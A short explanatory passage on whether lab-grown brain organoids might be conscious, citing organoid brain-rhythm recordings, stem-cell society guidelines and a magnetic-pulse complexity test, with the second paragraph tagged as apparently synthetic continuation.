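In 2019 Alysson Muotri's group at the University of California, San Diego, recorded rhythms in human cortical organoids that shared some features with the brain activity of premature babies. The recordings show that the tissue can develop complex activity without a body. They aren't good evidence of experience, because the organoids lacked the many regions and sensory input of a baby's brain. The International Society for Stem Cell Research said in its 2021 guidelines that there was no biological evidence that organoids were conscious or could feel pain.

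Good performance isn't much of a guide either. The Santa Cruz organoids learned to balance a pole, but a one-line formula can balance one too. A more direct test might come from medicine, where researchers send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how complex the response is. They calibrated the test partly on people who could say, after waking, whether they had been dreaming or aware. Researchers could measure an organoid's response in the same way, but they couldn't check the result against the organoid's own report.
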